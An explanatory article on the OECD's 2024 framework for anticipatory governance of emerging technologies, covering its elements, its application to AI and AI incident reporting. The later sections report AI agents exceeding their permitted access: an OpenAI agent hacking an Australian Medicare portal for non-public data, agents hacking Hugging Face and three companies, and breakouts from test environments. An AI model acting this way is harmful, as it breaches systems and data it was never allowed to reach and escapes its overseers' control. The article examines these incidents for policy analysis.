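# The OECD Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies (2024)

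## Where the framework came from and what authority it has

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is a policy paper on how governments can influence a new technology while researchers and companies are still developing it. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what is at stake), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation (rules that regulators test and revise as evidence arrives) and international co-operation. The paper is advisory, so no country is obliged to follow it.

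The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental forum where 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. The framework grew out of the work of its Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), where members do this for science, technology and innovation. A separate OECD project with a very similar name, introduced in *Anticipatory innovation governance* (Tõnurist and Hanson, 2020), deals with innovation inside the public sector itself.

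*Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology* (Winickoff, 2023), a slide presentation of the draft framework, defines emerging technologies as technologies in active development that expand and change quickly and whose course and effects are uncertain. Its examples are gene editing, synthetic biology, generative AI, immersive technologies and quantum technologies. Technology governance is the use of political, economic and administrative authority over the development, spread and operation of technology in society. This definition is deliberately broad. In a chapter of the OECD's 2018 Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer applied it to firms, civil society organisations and professional communities as well as governments, so a technical standard or a laboratory's code of conduct also counts as governance.

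### The Collingridge dilemma and two academic answers

The argument for acting early starts from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. As quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a society can still control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) changes the first half slightly, warning that early rules may constrain a technology too much and that later control may be expensive or impossible.

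Leaded petrol shows how long the late phase can last. It was first widely marketed in the United States in 1925, as Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. That year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the harm. By the mid-1970s cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the US and Europe. It took some 50 to 70 years for the United States and then Europe to phase out leaded petrol.

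The early half of the dilemma fits this case less well. A chemistry professor had warned the US Public Health Service as early as 1922, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. General Motors' chief chemist replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but conceded that the company had no experimental data. For decades afterwards, almost everyone who studied the question worked in the industry or was sponsored by it. So the ignorance came partly from who paid for research, and better foresight alone would not have prevented it.

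The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s. Some new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms that regulators already understand, such as air pollution from combustion. Others, such as civil aviation, are managed by a limited number of competent organisations that can build in layers of precaution. Control has been harder where the causal mechanism is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, or where the technology is a diffuse capability without clear boundaries. Two of the OECD's own examples of harm, mass surveillance with facial recognition and misinformation on social media, look much more like these harder cases than the easier ones.

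David Guston of Arizona State University developed the best-known academic version of "anticipatory governance". *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity combines foresight, public engagement, and integration, which brings other disciplines into scientific and engineering work. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston trace the idea to the US National Nanotechnology Initiative of 2001. That programme made "responsible development" a strategic goal and placed social scientists within nanoscale research, whereas the earlier Human Genome Initiative had kept its ethics programme more separate from the science.

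In a text box for Winickoff and Pfotenhauer's chapter, Guston wrote that anticipation means asking about plausible futures so that people can act now towards the ones they want, rather than predicting what an innovation will become. In his view, this does not resolve the Collingridge dilemma but offers "the best hope of living within it".

The second answer came from Europe and gave more weight to purposes. Von Schomberg (2013), then an official at the European Commission, observed in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* that states check the safety, quality and efficacy of products before sale but have no comparable procedure for judging whether a technology does any good, so market success is used as a substitute. He wanted innovators and other social actors to become "mutually responsive to each other" and public research to aim at the "right impacts". He took these impacts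 from the goals in the Treaty on European Union, which the EU's members had agreed to democratically and which include sustainable development, social justice and a high quality of life. A wider group of countries has no such text, and the OECD's successive drafts differ in how they handle values.

Both schools cite Collingridge, but his own remedies were different. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring small units with low fixed costs, so that mistakes are cheap to reverse. They find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. The same could be said of the OECD, whose answer relies on foresight, engagement and adaptable rules. Adaptable rules don't make the technology itself adaptable. Even if a regulator reviews its rules every year, changing course can be very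 expensive once the country has built a large, inflexible system around the technology. Small-scale trials come closest to Collingridge's advice, since they delay that commitment while people learn.

### From earlier OECD work to the 2024 text

Winickoff and Pfotenhauer's 2018 chapter brought both academic strands into the OECD. It included von Schomberg's definition and Guston's box, and argued for "upstream" governance, early in the innovation process. It proposed three ways to do this: involving the public in setting research agendas, developing technologies jointly with users (in test beds, for example), and taking values into account in design and standard-setting.

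In 2019 the OECD adopted Recommendations on artificial intelligence and on responsible innovation in neurotechnology, the devices and procedures that monitor or influence the brain and nervous system. It adopted another on agile regulatory governance in 2021. Winickoff lists these three as the key sources of the draft framework. The neurotechnology Recommendation is aimed at science policy officials and encourages early engagement, technical standards and codes of practice. The 2021 text recommends that regulators become more forward-looking. The framework is partly meant to get these two groups to work together.

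At the OECD Council's 2021 ministerial meeting, ministers recognised a need for standards on emerging technologies that reflect shared values and keep pace with innovation. In 2022 the OECD started the Global Forum on Technology for regular discussion of the long-term opportunities and risks of particular technologies. The OECD later offered the framework as a guide for those discussions.

The framework then went through three published stages: chapter 6 of the 2023 Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook, the draft that Winickoff presented on 20 September 2023, and the April 2024 paper.

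| | Outlook chapter, 2023 | Draft, September 2023 | Framework, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Values, four design criteria, three sets of tools | Values, six design considerations, four action pathways | Five elements, each with key actions |
| Values | Existing shared values, no new list | Foundational values and eight technology-specific ones | First element, with the values of liberal democracies as a starting point |
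| Knowledge | Technology assessment | Appraisal in three stages | Strategic intelligence |
| Participation | Societal and stakeholder engagement | Engagement pathway | Stakeholder engagement |
| Rules | Soft law | Guidelines and regulation | Agile regulation, with soft law as a complement |
| International co-operation | A design criterion without a tool of its own | No pathway | Fifth element |

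The largest addition concerns regulation. In its 2023 chapter, the OECD criticised international initiatives for often treating technology governance as a matter of better regulation. For adaptivity, it proposed soft law, meaning principles, standards, guidelines and codes of conduct without legal force. The September draft added regulation alongside soft law, as well as regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under temporarily relaxed or modified rules. By April 2024 the whole element was called "agile regulation", and the OECD described non-binding approaches as complementary. These changes brought the text closer to the 2021 Recommendation and to the daily work of regulators.

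The September draft had a layer of six considerations between the values and the actions: governance should be aligned, iterative, anticipatory, agile, engaged and inclusive. The final version removes this layer and spreads most of the considerations across its elements. For instance, agility moved to regulation and inclusion largely to engagement. This makes the framework easier to remember but blurs a useful distinction between the qualities good governance should have and the actions officials can take to achieve them.

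The April 2024 framework also broke up one of the draft's four pathways, "embedding values upstream". That pathway had five levers: orienting research, building collaborative platforms, interdisciplinary development, "by-design" approaches that build a value into the product, and stewardship through technology transfer, when a university or laboratory hands its invention to a company. The general instruction to embed values now sits under the first element. Collaborative platforms and interdisciplinary work moved to stakeholder engagement, and by-design approaches moved to agile regulation. The key actions in the OECD's policy highlights of the final framework include neither stewardship through technology transfer nor the draft's eight specific values, such as accountability, transparency and fair access to benefits. Under the highlights, governments should work out the relevant values for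 each technology through deliberation.

International co-operation has the most unusual history of the five elements. The 2023 chapter treated it as a quality that all the tools should serve, the September draft gave it no pathway, and the final text made it an element equal to the other four. This change suits the OECD, whose own contribution is to bring governments together. International co-operation is also the element over which any single government has the least control.

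### What "welcomed" means

The CSTP met at ministerial level in Paris on 23 and 24 April 2024. On the second day, the participants adopted the OECD's *Declaration on Transformative Science, Technology and Innovation Policies* (2024, OECD/LEGAL/0501). The framework is a separate document, which the OECD classes as a policy paper. Its companion, the OECD's *Agenda for Transformative Science, Technology, and Innovation Policies* (2024), is also a policy paper. It is broader and deals with directing research and innovation towards social goals. The CSTP had approved it by written procedure on 16 April.

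Three of the OECD's five categories of legal instrument are relevant here. Decisions of the OECD Council bind every member that does not abstain. Council Recommendations are not binding, but they express a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to implement them. Individual countries adopt substantive outcome documents at ministerial or similar meetings, usually to set general principles or long-term goals. The Declaration is one of these documents. The framework belongs to none of the five categories and is not a treaty. It does not carry even the non-binding commitment of the 2019 and 2021 Recommendations it draws on.

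The Declaration's wording confirms this, because the ministers who signed it "welcome" the framework rather than "commit" to it. They do commit to some of its substance, namely more anticipatory and agile innovation policies "as appropriate" and the promotion of strategic intelligence and foresight systems. But a government could ignore the framework and still say it had kept both commitments.

The Declaration's text lists 44 countries and the European Union as signatories. The countries are every OECD member except Israel, plus Argentina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, the Philippines, Romania and Thailand. This list is a better authority than the event's web page, where the OECD (2024) wrote that more than 50 countries and international organisations "adhered". In its press release, the OECD (2024) also gave a figure of more than 50 countries, but it was counting those with high-level representatives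 at the meeting.

The news outlet Science|Business reported from the meeting that China sent representatives below ministerial level and did not endorse the framework. India and Brazil are not on the Declaration's list either. These absences matter most for the fifth element. According to the framework, in a passage quoted by Science|Business, "deepening competition" between countries can put downward pressure on controls, and China is one of the main competitors in several of these technologies.

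The OECD's web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* now calls the framework a "lighthouse instrument", a phrase with no legal meaning. The framework could still gain authority indirectly. The OECD says it might guide future legal instruments, and a Recommendation based on it would carry the expectation of effort that the framework lacks. The Declaration sets no date for such a step, but it welcomes further dialogue on follow-up in the CSTP and a review of progress five to ten years after adoption, between 2029 and 2034.

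## How the five elements are meant to work

The OECD calls the five elements interdependent and sets no fixed order for them. They can run as a loop. A government decides which values matter, studies a technology, consults people with a stake in it, chooses rules or trials, and works towards common norms with other countries. Depending on the results of a trial, officials may then return to the study or even reconsider the values. How much effort each element needs depends on how developed the technology is and what concerns it raises.

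### Guiding values

Officials start with foundational values, which are the ethical, political, economic and cultural ideals that a society already shares. They then add values specific to the technology. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) illustrates the difference with the OECD's AI Principles, in which respect for human rights and privacy is foundational, while transparency and explainability are specific to AI. In neurotechnology, the general value of privacy becomes the narrower value of protecting people's brain data.

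The OECD proposes using deliberation to move from general values to values specific to a technology. It recommends that governments create forums within and across communities, help people take part and protect the quality of the information participants rely on. Through these forums, participants should define and rank the values for that technology.

Funders can then apply these values when they set research agendas, scientists when they design projects, engineers when they design products and regulators when they write rules. The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), a guide to applying the 2019 Recommendation, gives examples. Funders can favour projects with a clear benefit to health, or reserve part of a budget for work on inclusion. Ethics boards can examine the cybersecurity of a proposed study as well as the safety of its participants. Developers can practise "safety by design",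 for instance by having authorised hackers attack a device to find its weaknesses.

Some of these entry points have much more force than others. From 2021 the US National Institutes of Health withdrew applications to some programmes before review if they lacked a plan for including diverse perspectives. Such a condition affects only researchers who seek public money, so for privately funded technology more depends on product design and regulation.

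### Strategic intelligence in three stages

The OECD has worked out strategic intelligence in more procedural detail than the other elements. In Winickoff's draft, it has three stages, each costing more than the last, so that governments spend the most on the technologies that seem to need it.

It begins with horizon scanning, a regular search across all early-stage technologies for weak signals of something important. Winickoff divides a scan within one field into three steps: gathering information about a wide range of changes, ranking them by urgency or potential impact, and working out what they could mean for the economy and society. Horizon scanning produces a short list of technologies that deserve a closer look.

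Scanners often skip the last of these steps. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, observes that scanning had recently become automated and stops once it has delivered its information. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, which draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, also reports difficulty interpreting early signals.

Officials then make a preliminary diagnosis by assessing the technology on six dimensions: uncertainty, risk, social licence (whether the public accepts it), pace of emergence, strategic importance and governance gaps (problems that existing rules do not cover). These names come from the 2023 draft. The OECD's policy highlights of the final framework mention six dimensions without listing them, so the final names may differ. From the diagnosis, officials should be able to judge how concerned to be about the technology and whether it is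 time to intervene.

The OECD's 2023 chapter had a shorter list of characteristics, which included potential benefits as well as risks. The six dimensions don't list benefits separately. Strategic importance covers some of them, but it could miss a rare-disease treatment that matters enormously to a few thousand patients but has little bearing on national strategy.

The third stage is a deeper appraisal, in which officials choose tools to fill the gaps they have found in their knowledge. The OECD followed the framework with a primer for policymakers new to these tools, Robinson and Doherty's *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance* (2025). The table shows which dimensions each tool informs, according to the draft, and when to use it, according to the summary of the primer in SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies*.

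| Tool | What officials get from it | Dimensions it informs (2023 draft) | When it is most useful (2025 primer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Early signals of important developments | Uncertainty | Setting objectives; also implementation and review |
| Strategic foresight | Several alternative futures | Social licence, strategic importance | All phases |
| Expert-driven technology assessment | Expert analysis of likely effects on society | Governance gaps, social licence | All phases |
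| Participatory technology assessment | The same, with citizens and stakeholders involved | Governance gaps, social licence | All phases, especially implementation and review |
| Text mining | Patterns in scientific papers and patents | Not in the draft | Setting objectives; especially implementation and review |
| Forecasting | An estimate of how fast the field is moving | Pace | Not among the primer's five tools |
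| Early-stage risk assessment | A test of existing ways of assessing and regulating risk | Risk, governance gaps | Not among the primer's five tools |

The two tools that mostly collect signals, scanning and text mining, are of limited use while officials are designing a policy, because officials can know that a technology is coming without knowing which rule to write. Foresight is more useful at that stage because officials can test versions of a policy against several possible futures and keep the one that works in most of them.

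Technology assessment is the oldest of these practices in government. The US Congress set up an office for it about 50 years ago, and European parliaments later followed. In its 2023 chapter, the OECD advises assessors to match the method to the purpose, be clear whether they are studying one technology or a whole system such as transport, and state the values and biases of participants. It also reports criticism that participatory assessments often have little effect on decisions.

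That criticism applies well beyond participatory work. Appraisal under the framework produces knowledge, but someone else has to decide how to use it. The OECD's *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* describes anticipatory processes in government as "insufficiently connected with policy development". Meyer, in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, argues that decision-makers' willingness to use foresight matters more than flaws in the analysis. His examples include a 1990 US intelligence estimate that correctly predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia. His cases come from security policy, but technology policy is likely to have a similar problem. The framework's key actions include co-ordination between agencies, but they don't require any minister or regulator to respond to an appraisal. A government that wanted the procedure to work would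 probably have to add that requirement itself.

### How the diagnosis shapes engagement

Officials use the same six dimensions to decide how many groups to involve in a decision and how deeply. Neither the draft nor the policy highlights gives a formula for this, but some of the logic is easy to infer. If public acceptance is weak, officials need to involve more groups, because specialists alone cannot say what is troubling people. When uncertainty is high, one consultation will soon be out of date, so officials should plan several.

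The OECD accepts that assessors may have to restrict participation when they are short of time. The public may therefore have the least time to give its views on the fast-moving, risky technologies on which it most needs a say.

The OECD distinguishes three modes of engagement by depth. Capacity-building prepares people to take part, for example by training scientists to communicate, and runs throughout the innovation process. Communication and consultation usually happen before or during research planning and often influence decisions indirectly. In co-creation, participants help shape the technology itself, typically while developers are building prototypes or testing at scale.

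In Germany's 2022 IdeenLauf ("flow of ideas") consultation, citizens sent in more than 14,000 questions for science. Scientists and selected citizens discussed a consolidated version, and the public then commented online before the final report went to policymakers and researchers. Letting people start from their own questions helped. Few people can say much about a technology that isn't yet a product, so Winickoff recommends building the discussion around goals or future uses. He also wants organisers to tell participants how they used the results. Consultation is supposed to build trust, but it can damage trust if officials have already made up their minds.

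### Rules, trials and soft law

The OECD wants regulators to revise rules using evidence about how a technology and the existing rules are working. They should do this repeatedly, and agencies should work together when a technology falls under more than one of them.

Some of the evidence comes from trials in testbeds and sandboxes. Engineers use a testbed to find out whether a product works and can be scaled up. A sandbox usually comes later in the product's development, when regulators relax a rule to find out whether the rule works. For example, a drone company might use a testbed to check its navigation system. If the law required a pilot to keep every drone in sight, the company would need a sandbox to try flights out of the pilot's sight, and the regulator would learn whether the requirement was still necessary.

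The OECD also recommends outcome-based rules, under which the regulator sets the result and the company chooses how to achieve it. These rules suit a new technology because nobody yet knows the best method, but the regulator must be able to measure the outcome fairly soon. A rule on leaded petrol introduced only once the harm was measurable would have come far too late.

Soft law can fill some of the gap while there are no binding rules. Winickoff's draft includes conditions for making this work, such as monitoring and credible sanctions for misconduct. Without these, a company can get good publicity from signing a code without changing its behavior.

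### Routes to international norms

International co-operation starts with regular discussion in forums that include many countries. Governments can then develop common analysis and agree on what counts as evidence, co-operate on research and its ethics, and write principles, guidelines or technical standards. The OECD describes these as pathways that reinforce each other. Agreement on evidence may be the most useful of them, since countries that measure a risk differently will find it hard to agree on a limit.

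The process is slow. The neurotechnology Recommendation took five years of consultation, from 2015 to 2019, and is still non-binding. Technical standards can have more practical effect, because a company that wants its product to work with other companies' products has a commercial reason to follow them.

### A worked example: quantum computing

Quantum computers use the behaviour of particles at atomic scale to process information. They could bring advances in health care, finance and industry, but a powerful enough machine could break much of the encryption that now protects communications and payments. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the OECD.

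| Dimension | Illustrative rating | Reason | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Nobody knows which uses will pay off, or when | Repeat a horizon scan of the quantum field |
| Risk | High for long-lived secrets, lower elsewhere | Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later | Identify the data that must stay secret longest and protect it first |
| Social licence | Largely untested | Few people have formed a view | Build public knowledge, then consult on particular uses |
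| Pace of emergence | Medium | Hardware is improving, but experts disagree about dates | Update forecasts regularly |
| Strategic importance | High | The technology matters for both the economy and security | Use foresight to examine supply chains and access |
| Governance gaps | Medium | Quantum-resistant encryption standards exist, but many systems do not use them | Set deadlines for switching and co-ordinate them internationally |

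Some of this is already happening. Science|Business reported that the Netherlands and Canada had set up horizon scans on where quantum technologies might lead.

Turning the six ratings into a decision is difficult. One government might average them and keep watching, while another might treat any high rating as a reason to act and start replacing its encryption at once. Winickoff writes that appraisal can show when certain tools "might be triggered", but neither his draft nor the policy highlights include trigger levels or weights, so both governments could say they had followed the procedure. The second would have made the better choice, because thieves may copy encrypted data years before anyone can read it.

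A later OECD summary of the framework describes the risks and benefits of quantum computing as "more speculative and removed from the present moment" than those of synthetic biology. This is reasonable for most applications but wrong for encryption. A single rating for a technology can hide its one urgent use, so officials would do better to rate the main applications separately.

Officials also can't tell from the ratings which policy to choose. High strategic importance could justify more research funding, tighter export controls or both. Values may conflict too. Openness is a reason to publish quantum research and share it across borders, while security is sometimes a reason to keep it at home, and the OECD's 2023 chapter includes both among the values that governments commonly invoke. The OECD wants people to deliberate and set priorities, but it offers no rule for cases where they still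 disagree.

Leaving this to judgement is defensible, because fixed weights would fit some technologies badly and a total score would look more precise than the evidence behind it. But it makes it hard for outsiders to tell a poor application of the framework from an honest difference of opinion. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its own thresholds before it rates anything.

### The objection from unpredictability

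The procedure assumes that officials can learn something useful about a technology that may barely exist. Critics doubt this, and some think the attempt does harm. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical debates about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that speculative ethics starts with a possibility ("if this could be done") and then treats the consequences as though they were already on their way. He argued that because people have limited attention for ethical problems, imagined ones can crowd out those that already exist.

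In its 2023 chapter, the OECD argues that exploring several possible paths for a technology is necessary and can create policy options, even though predicting a particular path is "notoriously difficult or even impossible". On this view, officials need to avoid policies that would fail in most of the possible futures, which they can do without knowing which one will arrive.

That answers the complaint about prediction well, though the OECD does not rely only on exploration. Winickoff includes forecasting among the appraisal tools, and the later summary mentions forecasting but not foresight.

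The complaint about attention is harder to answer. The staged procedure helps, because a scan takes relatively little work and only some technologies go on to a full appraisal. But someone still has to choose which futures to explore, and a dramatic one is more likely to be chosen than a dull one. Scenarios are also difficult to prove wrong. An article summarised by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, acknowledges that strategic foresight has reliability problems as policy evidence, and proposes robustness, appropriateness and inclusivity as conditions for accepting it. Governments could add a simpler check by reviewing their old scans every few years to see what they missed and what never happened.

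The objection is also stronger against some kinds of speculation than others. Quantum computers large enough to threaten encryption do not yet exist, but the mathematics of what they could do is well understood. A scenario about how brain implants will change friendship in 2050 has no such basis. Officials can reasonably spend more on the first kind of question, even when both technologies look equally far away.

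### Vested interests

The people who know most about an early technology usually work on it or have invested in it. A government that wants to act early will depend on these people, who have reasons to exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks or shape the rules to suit their products. The OECD warns that "vocal vested interests" should not dominate engagement. Yet several of the framework's key actions involve companies more closely in policymaking, including joint platforms with industry and early work with the private sector on responsible innovation.

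The framework's safeguards are scattered across the five elements. Organisers of public engagement should recruit a diverse group, give it balanced information and be open about the process. For soft law, Winickoff's draft calls for oversight to prevent undue influence, an understanding of why companies join voluntary schemes, and regular open reviews to avoid distorting the market. The key actions in the policy highlights don't repeat these specific protections. Neither document tells governments to make participants disclose their financial interests, or to pay civil society groups for the time to take part, which companies can easily spare.

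The most useful protection may be public support for national institutes that carry out foresight and technology assessment, which the OECD presents as capacity-building. In the leaded petrol case, even a diverse panel would have had mostly industry-funded studies to consider.

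## What the framework adds when applied to AI

In the OECD paper *Steering AI's Future* (February 2025), Perset and colleagues apply the framework to AI by sorting existing initiatives, most of them the OECD's own, under the five elements. They wanted to illustrate how the elements apply to AI and to draw lessons for other technologies.

### The OECD's map of AI initiatives

Perset and colleagues place the OECD AI Principles under guiding values. Forty-two countries adopted the principles in 2019, and the OECD updated them in May 2024. Five of the ten principles set out values for trustworthy AI, and the other five are recommendations to governments. Their clearest influence has been on definitions. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws or guidance. An online catalogue of tools and metrics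 is meant to help developers apply the principles, for example by finding ways to reduce bias or explain a system's decisions. Perset and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which tools work best. Users can add their own experiences to the catalogue, but these are a weak substitute for independent testing.

The main source of strategic intelligence is the AI Incidents Monitor, launched in November 2023. It uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI incidents and hazards in reputable international news media. Officials can use it to see which kinds of reported failure are becoming more common. It cannot detect failures that journalists have not reported, and a rising count may only mean that press coverage of AI has increased. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that the data are probably incomplete and may be unrepresentative. In early 2025 the OECD was developing a way for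 outsiders to submit incidents, and it planned to add court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures looks further ahead. Since July 2023 it has reviewed research, held expert discussions, consulted the public, and identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. Its priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, harm from AI systems whose objectives don't match people's values, and institutions that cannot keep up. These look well chosen after the events of 2026, although with 38 risks on the list, some were likely to come true.

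For stakeholder engagement, the paper distinguishes three levels:

- **Informative:** the OECD publishes data and a weekly blog, and runs a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members.
- **Consultative:** it asks for comments on particular projects, such as its system for classifying AI.
- **Collaborative:** participants work together in bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, and a network of more than 400 experts.

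These levels come from earlier OECD work on open government and don't match the framework's own modes of capacity-building, consultation and co-creation. The collaborative bodies consist mainly of officials and specialists, including some from trade unions and civil society. Ordinary citizens therefore have the smallest role at the level where participants have the most influence.

Sandboxes, which typically last about six months, are the main example of agile regulation. Norway's data protection authority opened one in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data, Singapore started one for generative AI in October 2023, and Spain set one up to clarify the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

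| | Benefits | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Evidence for later rules; closer contact with companies | Too little technical expertise; products that need several kinds of specialist; choosing which firms to admit |
| Firms | Faster approval, clearer rules and better access to capital | Unclear selection criteria and a limited number of places |
| Consumers | Earlier access to new and possibly safer products | Harm if the sandbox or its safeguards are badly run |

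A six-month trial may be enough to learn whether a privacy rule suits one hospital's software, but it is less suitable for a general-purpose model, which the developer may replace before the trial ends.

The paper also covers due diligence, in which a company looks for harm it might cause or contribute to and tries to prevent it. The OECD has recommended responsible conduct to multinational companies since 1976. An AI developer could begin by setting limits on what it will build, then study who might misuse the system, design safeguards and consult affected communities. The OECD expects investors and suppliers to use their influence too. In 2023, for instance, Norway's $1.4 trillion wealth fund said it would ask the companies it invests in to show that they managed AI responsibly.

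Perset and colleagues hope that AI companies will converge on common standards as the gold trade did. Several major gold markets require traders to show that they follow the OECD's standards, which gives traders a commercial reason to comply even though the standards are voluntary. However, no similar group controls entry to the AI market.

On international co-operation, the paper mostly lists existing efforts, including a UN advisory body, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries addressed the safety of advanced AI.

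Nearly all of this work began before April 2024. The later items include the update of the AI Principles and the merger with the Global Partnership, and Perset and colleagues credit neither to the framework. They also don't rate AI on the framework's six dimensions or identify a government decision that the framework changed. The paper classifies existing work but cannot show that the framework improved it. The classification is still useful as a checklist. For example, a government might notice that it has principles and a sandbox but lacks reliable information about failures, a gap that turned out to matter a great deal in 2026.

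### Voluntary reports and binding ones

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. According to Brookings, the G7 promised in a March 2024 declaration to monitor, with the OECD's support, how companies applied the code. The resulting reporting framework started in February 2025 and produced 25 public reports that year.

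The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, HAIP 2.0, on 28 May. More than 50 organisations promised to use it. The published list included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

Some of the most useful answers concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, often using tools such as web browsers. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi report that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 describe specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, the data it can access and the other systems it connects to. This gap is worrying because a model that is harmless in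 a chat window may be able to break into a website once it can browse the internet and run code.

These are the organisations' own accounts of their practices. The OECD publishes them in full but warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The new American state laws, by contrast, require companies to report particular events. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) sets out the reporting deadlines.

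| | HAIP 2.0 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding from the start of 2027 |
| Who reports | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses advanced AI | Developers of frontier AI | Developers of frontier AI |
| What they report | How they manage risks | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined in essentially the same way |
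| When | At any time, with yearly updates encouraged | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |

The state laws' weakness is their narrow definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta find that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met this definition. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said this fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

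OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required a report, since the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance lists cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

A serious near miss can therefore go unreported under both systems. A company can describe its safety practices at length under HAIP 2.0 without disclosing a particular breach, while a state law may apply only once the consequences are grave. An anticipatory regulator most needs to hear about near misses, because they reveal a problem while there is still time to act. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the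 serious ones. This would improve strategic intelligence more than another voluntary questionnaire would, although companies would need a clear definition of a near miss to avoid sending regulators too many trivial reports.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents later tabled in parliament into a timeline, which shows that news of the breach spread slowly.

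OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there noticed the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The company apologised and accepted that it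 should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of 12 August would have shortened the delay by almost four weeks, provided that it covered this kind of breach and the report went to Australia. It would not have shortened the first 54 days. To do that, companies would need to monitor their agents more closely while they are running.

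Public tools for strategic intelligence could not have filled the gap, because even governments with excellent foresight can depend on companies for basic facts about incidents. Australia might have learned from horizon scanning that AI agents would soon be able to hack websites, but not that one had done so on 19 June. The AI Incidents Monitor depends on news reports, and journalists did not yet know. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

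The OECD's experts had anticipated part of this. Their 2024 priority policy options include requiring or encouraging companies to disclose key information about some AI systems. The framework's strategic intelligence had produced a sensible proposal, but governments had not turned it into an adequate duty to report. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, after the kind of incident that earlier action was meant to address.

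In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The pilot would begin with common incident categories and secure reporting. This follows the framework's advice to agree on evidence first, but the plan has no timetable and would still depend on companies being willing to report.

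### The American position

Under President Joe Biden, the United States signed the 2024 Declaration, which makes a qualified commitment to anticipatory and agile policies. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These positions are less contradictory than they sound. The Declaration does not require governments to pass binding AI laws, and a government can describe voluntary commitments as agile. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that promises four layers of controls and audits. Still, the OECD treats soft law as a complement to regulation, and Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The accord could improve public intelligence if officials receive the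 audit results; otherwise, the federal government will know mainly what companies choose to tell it.

### What European experts thought would last

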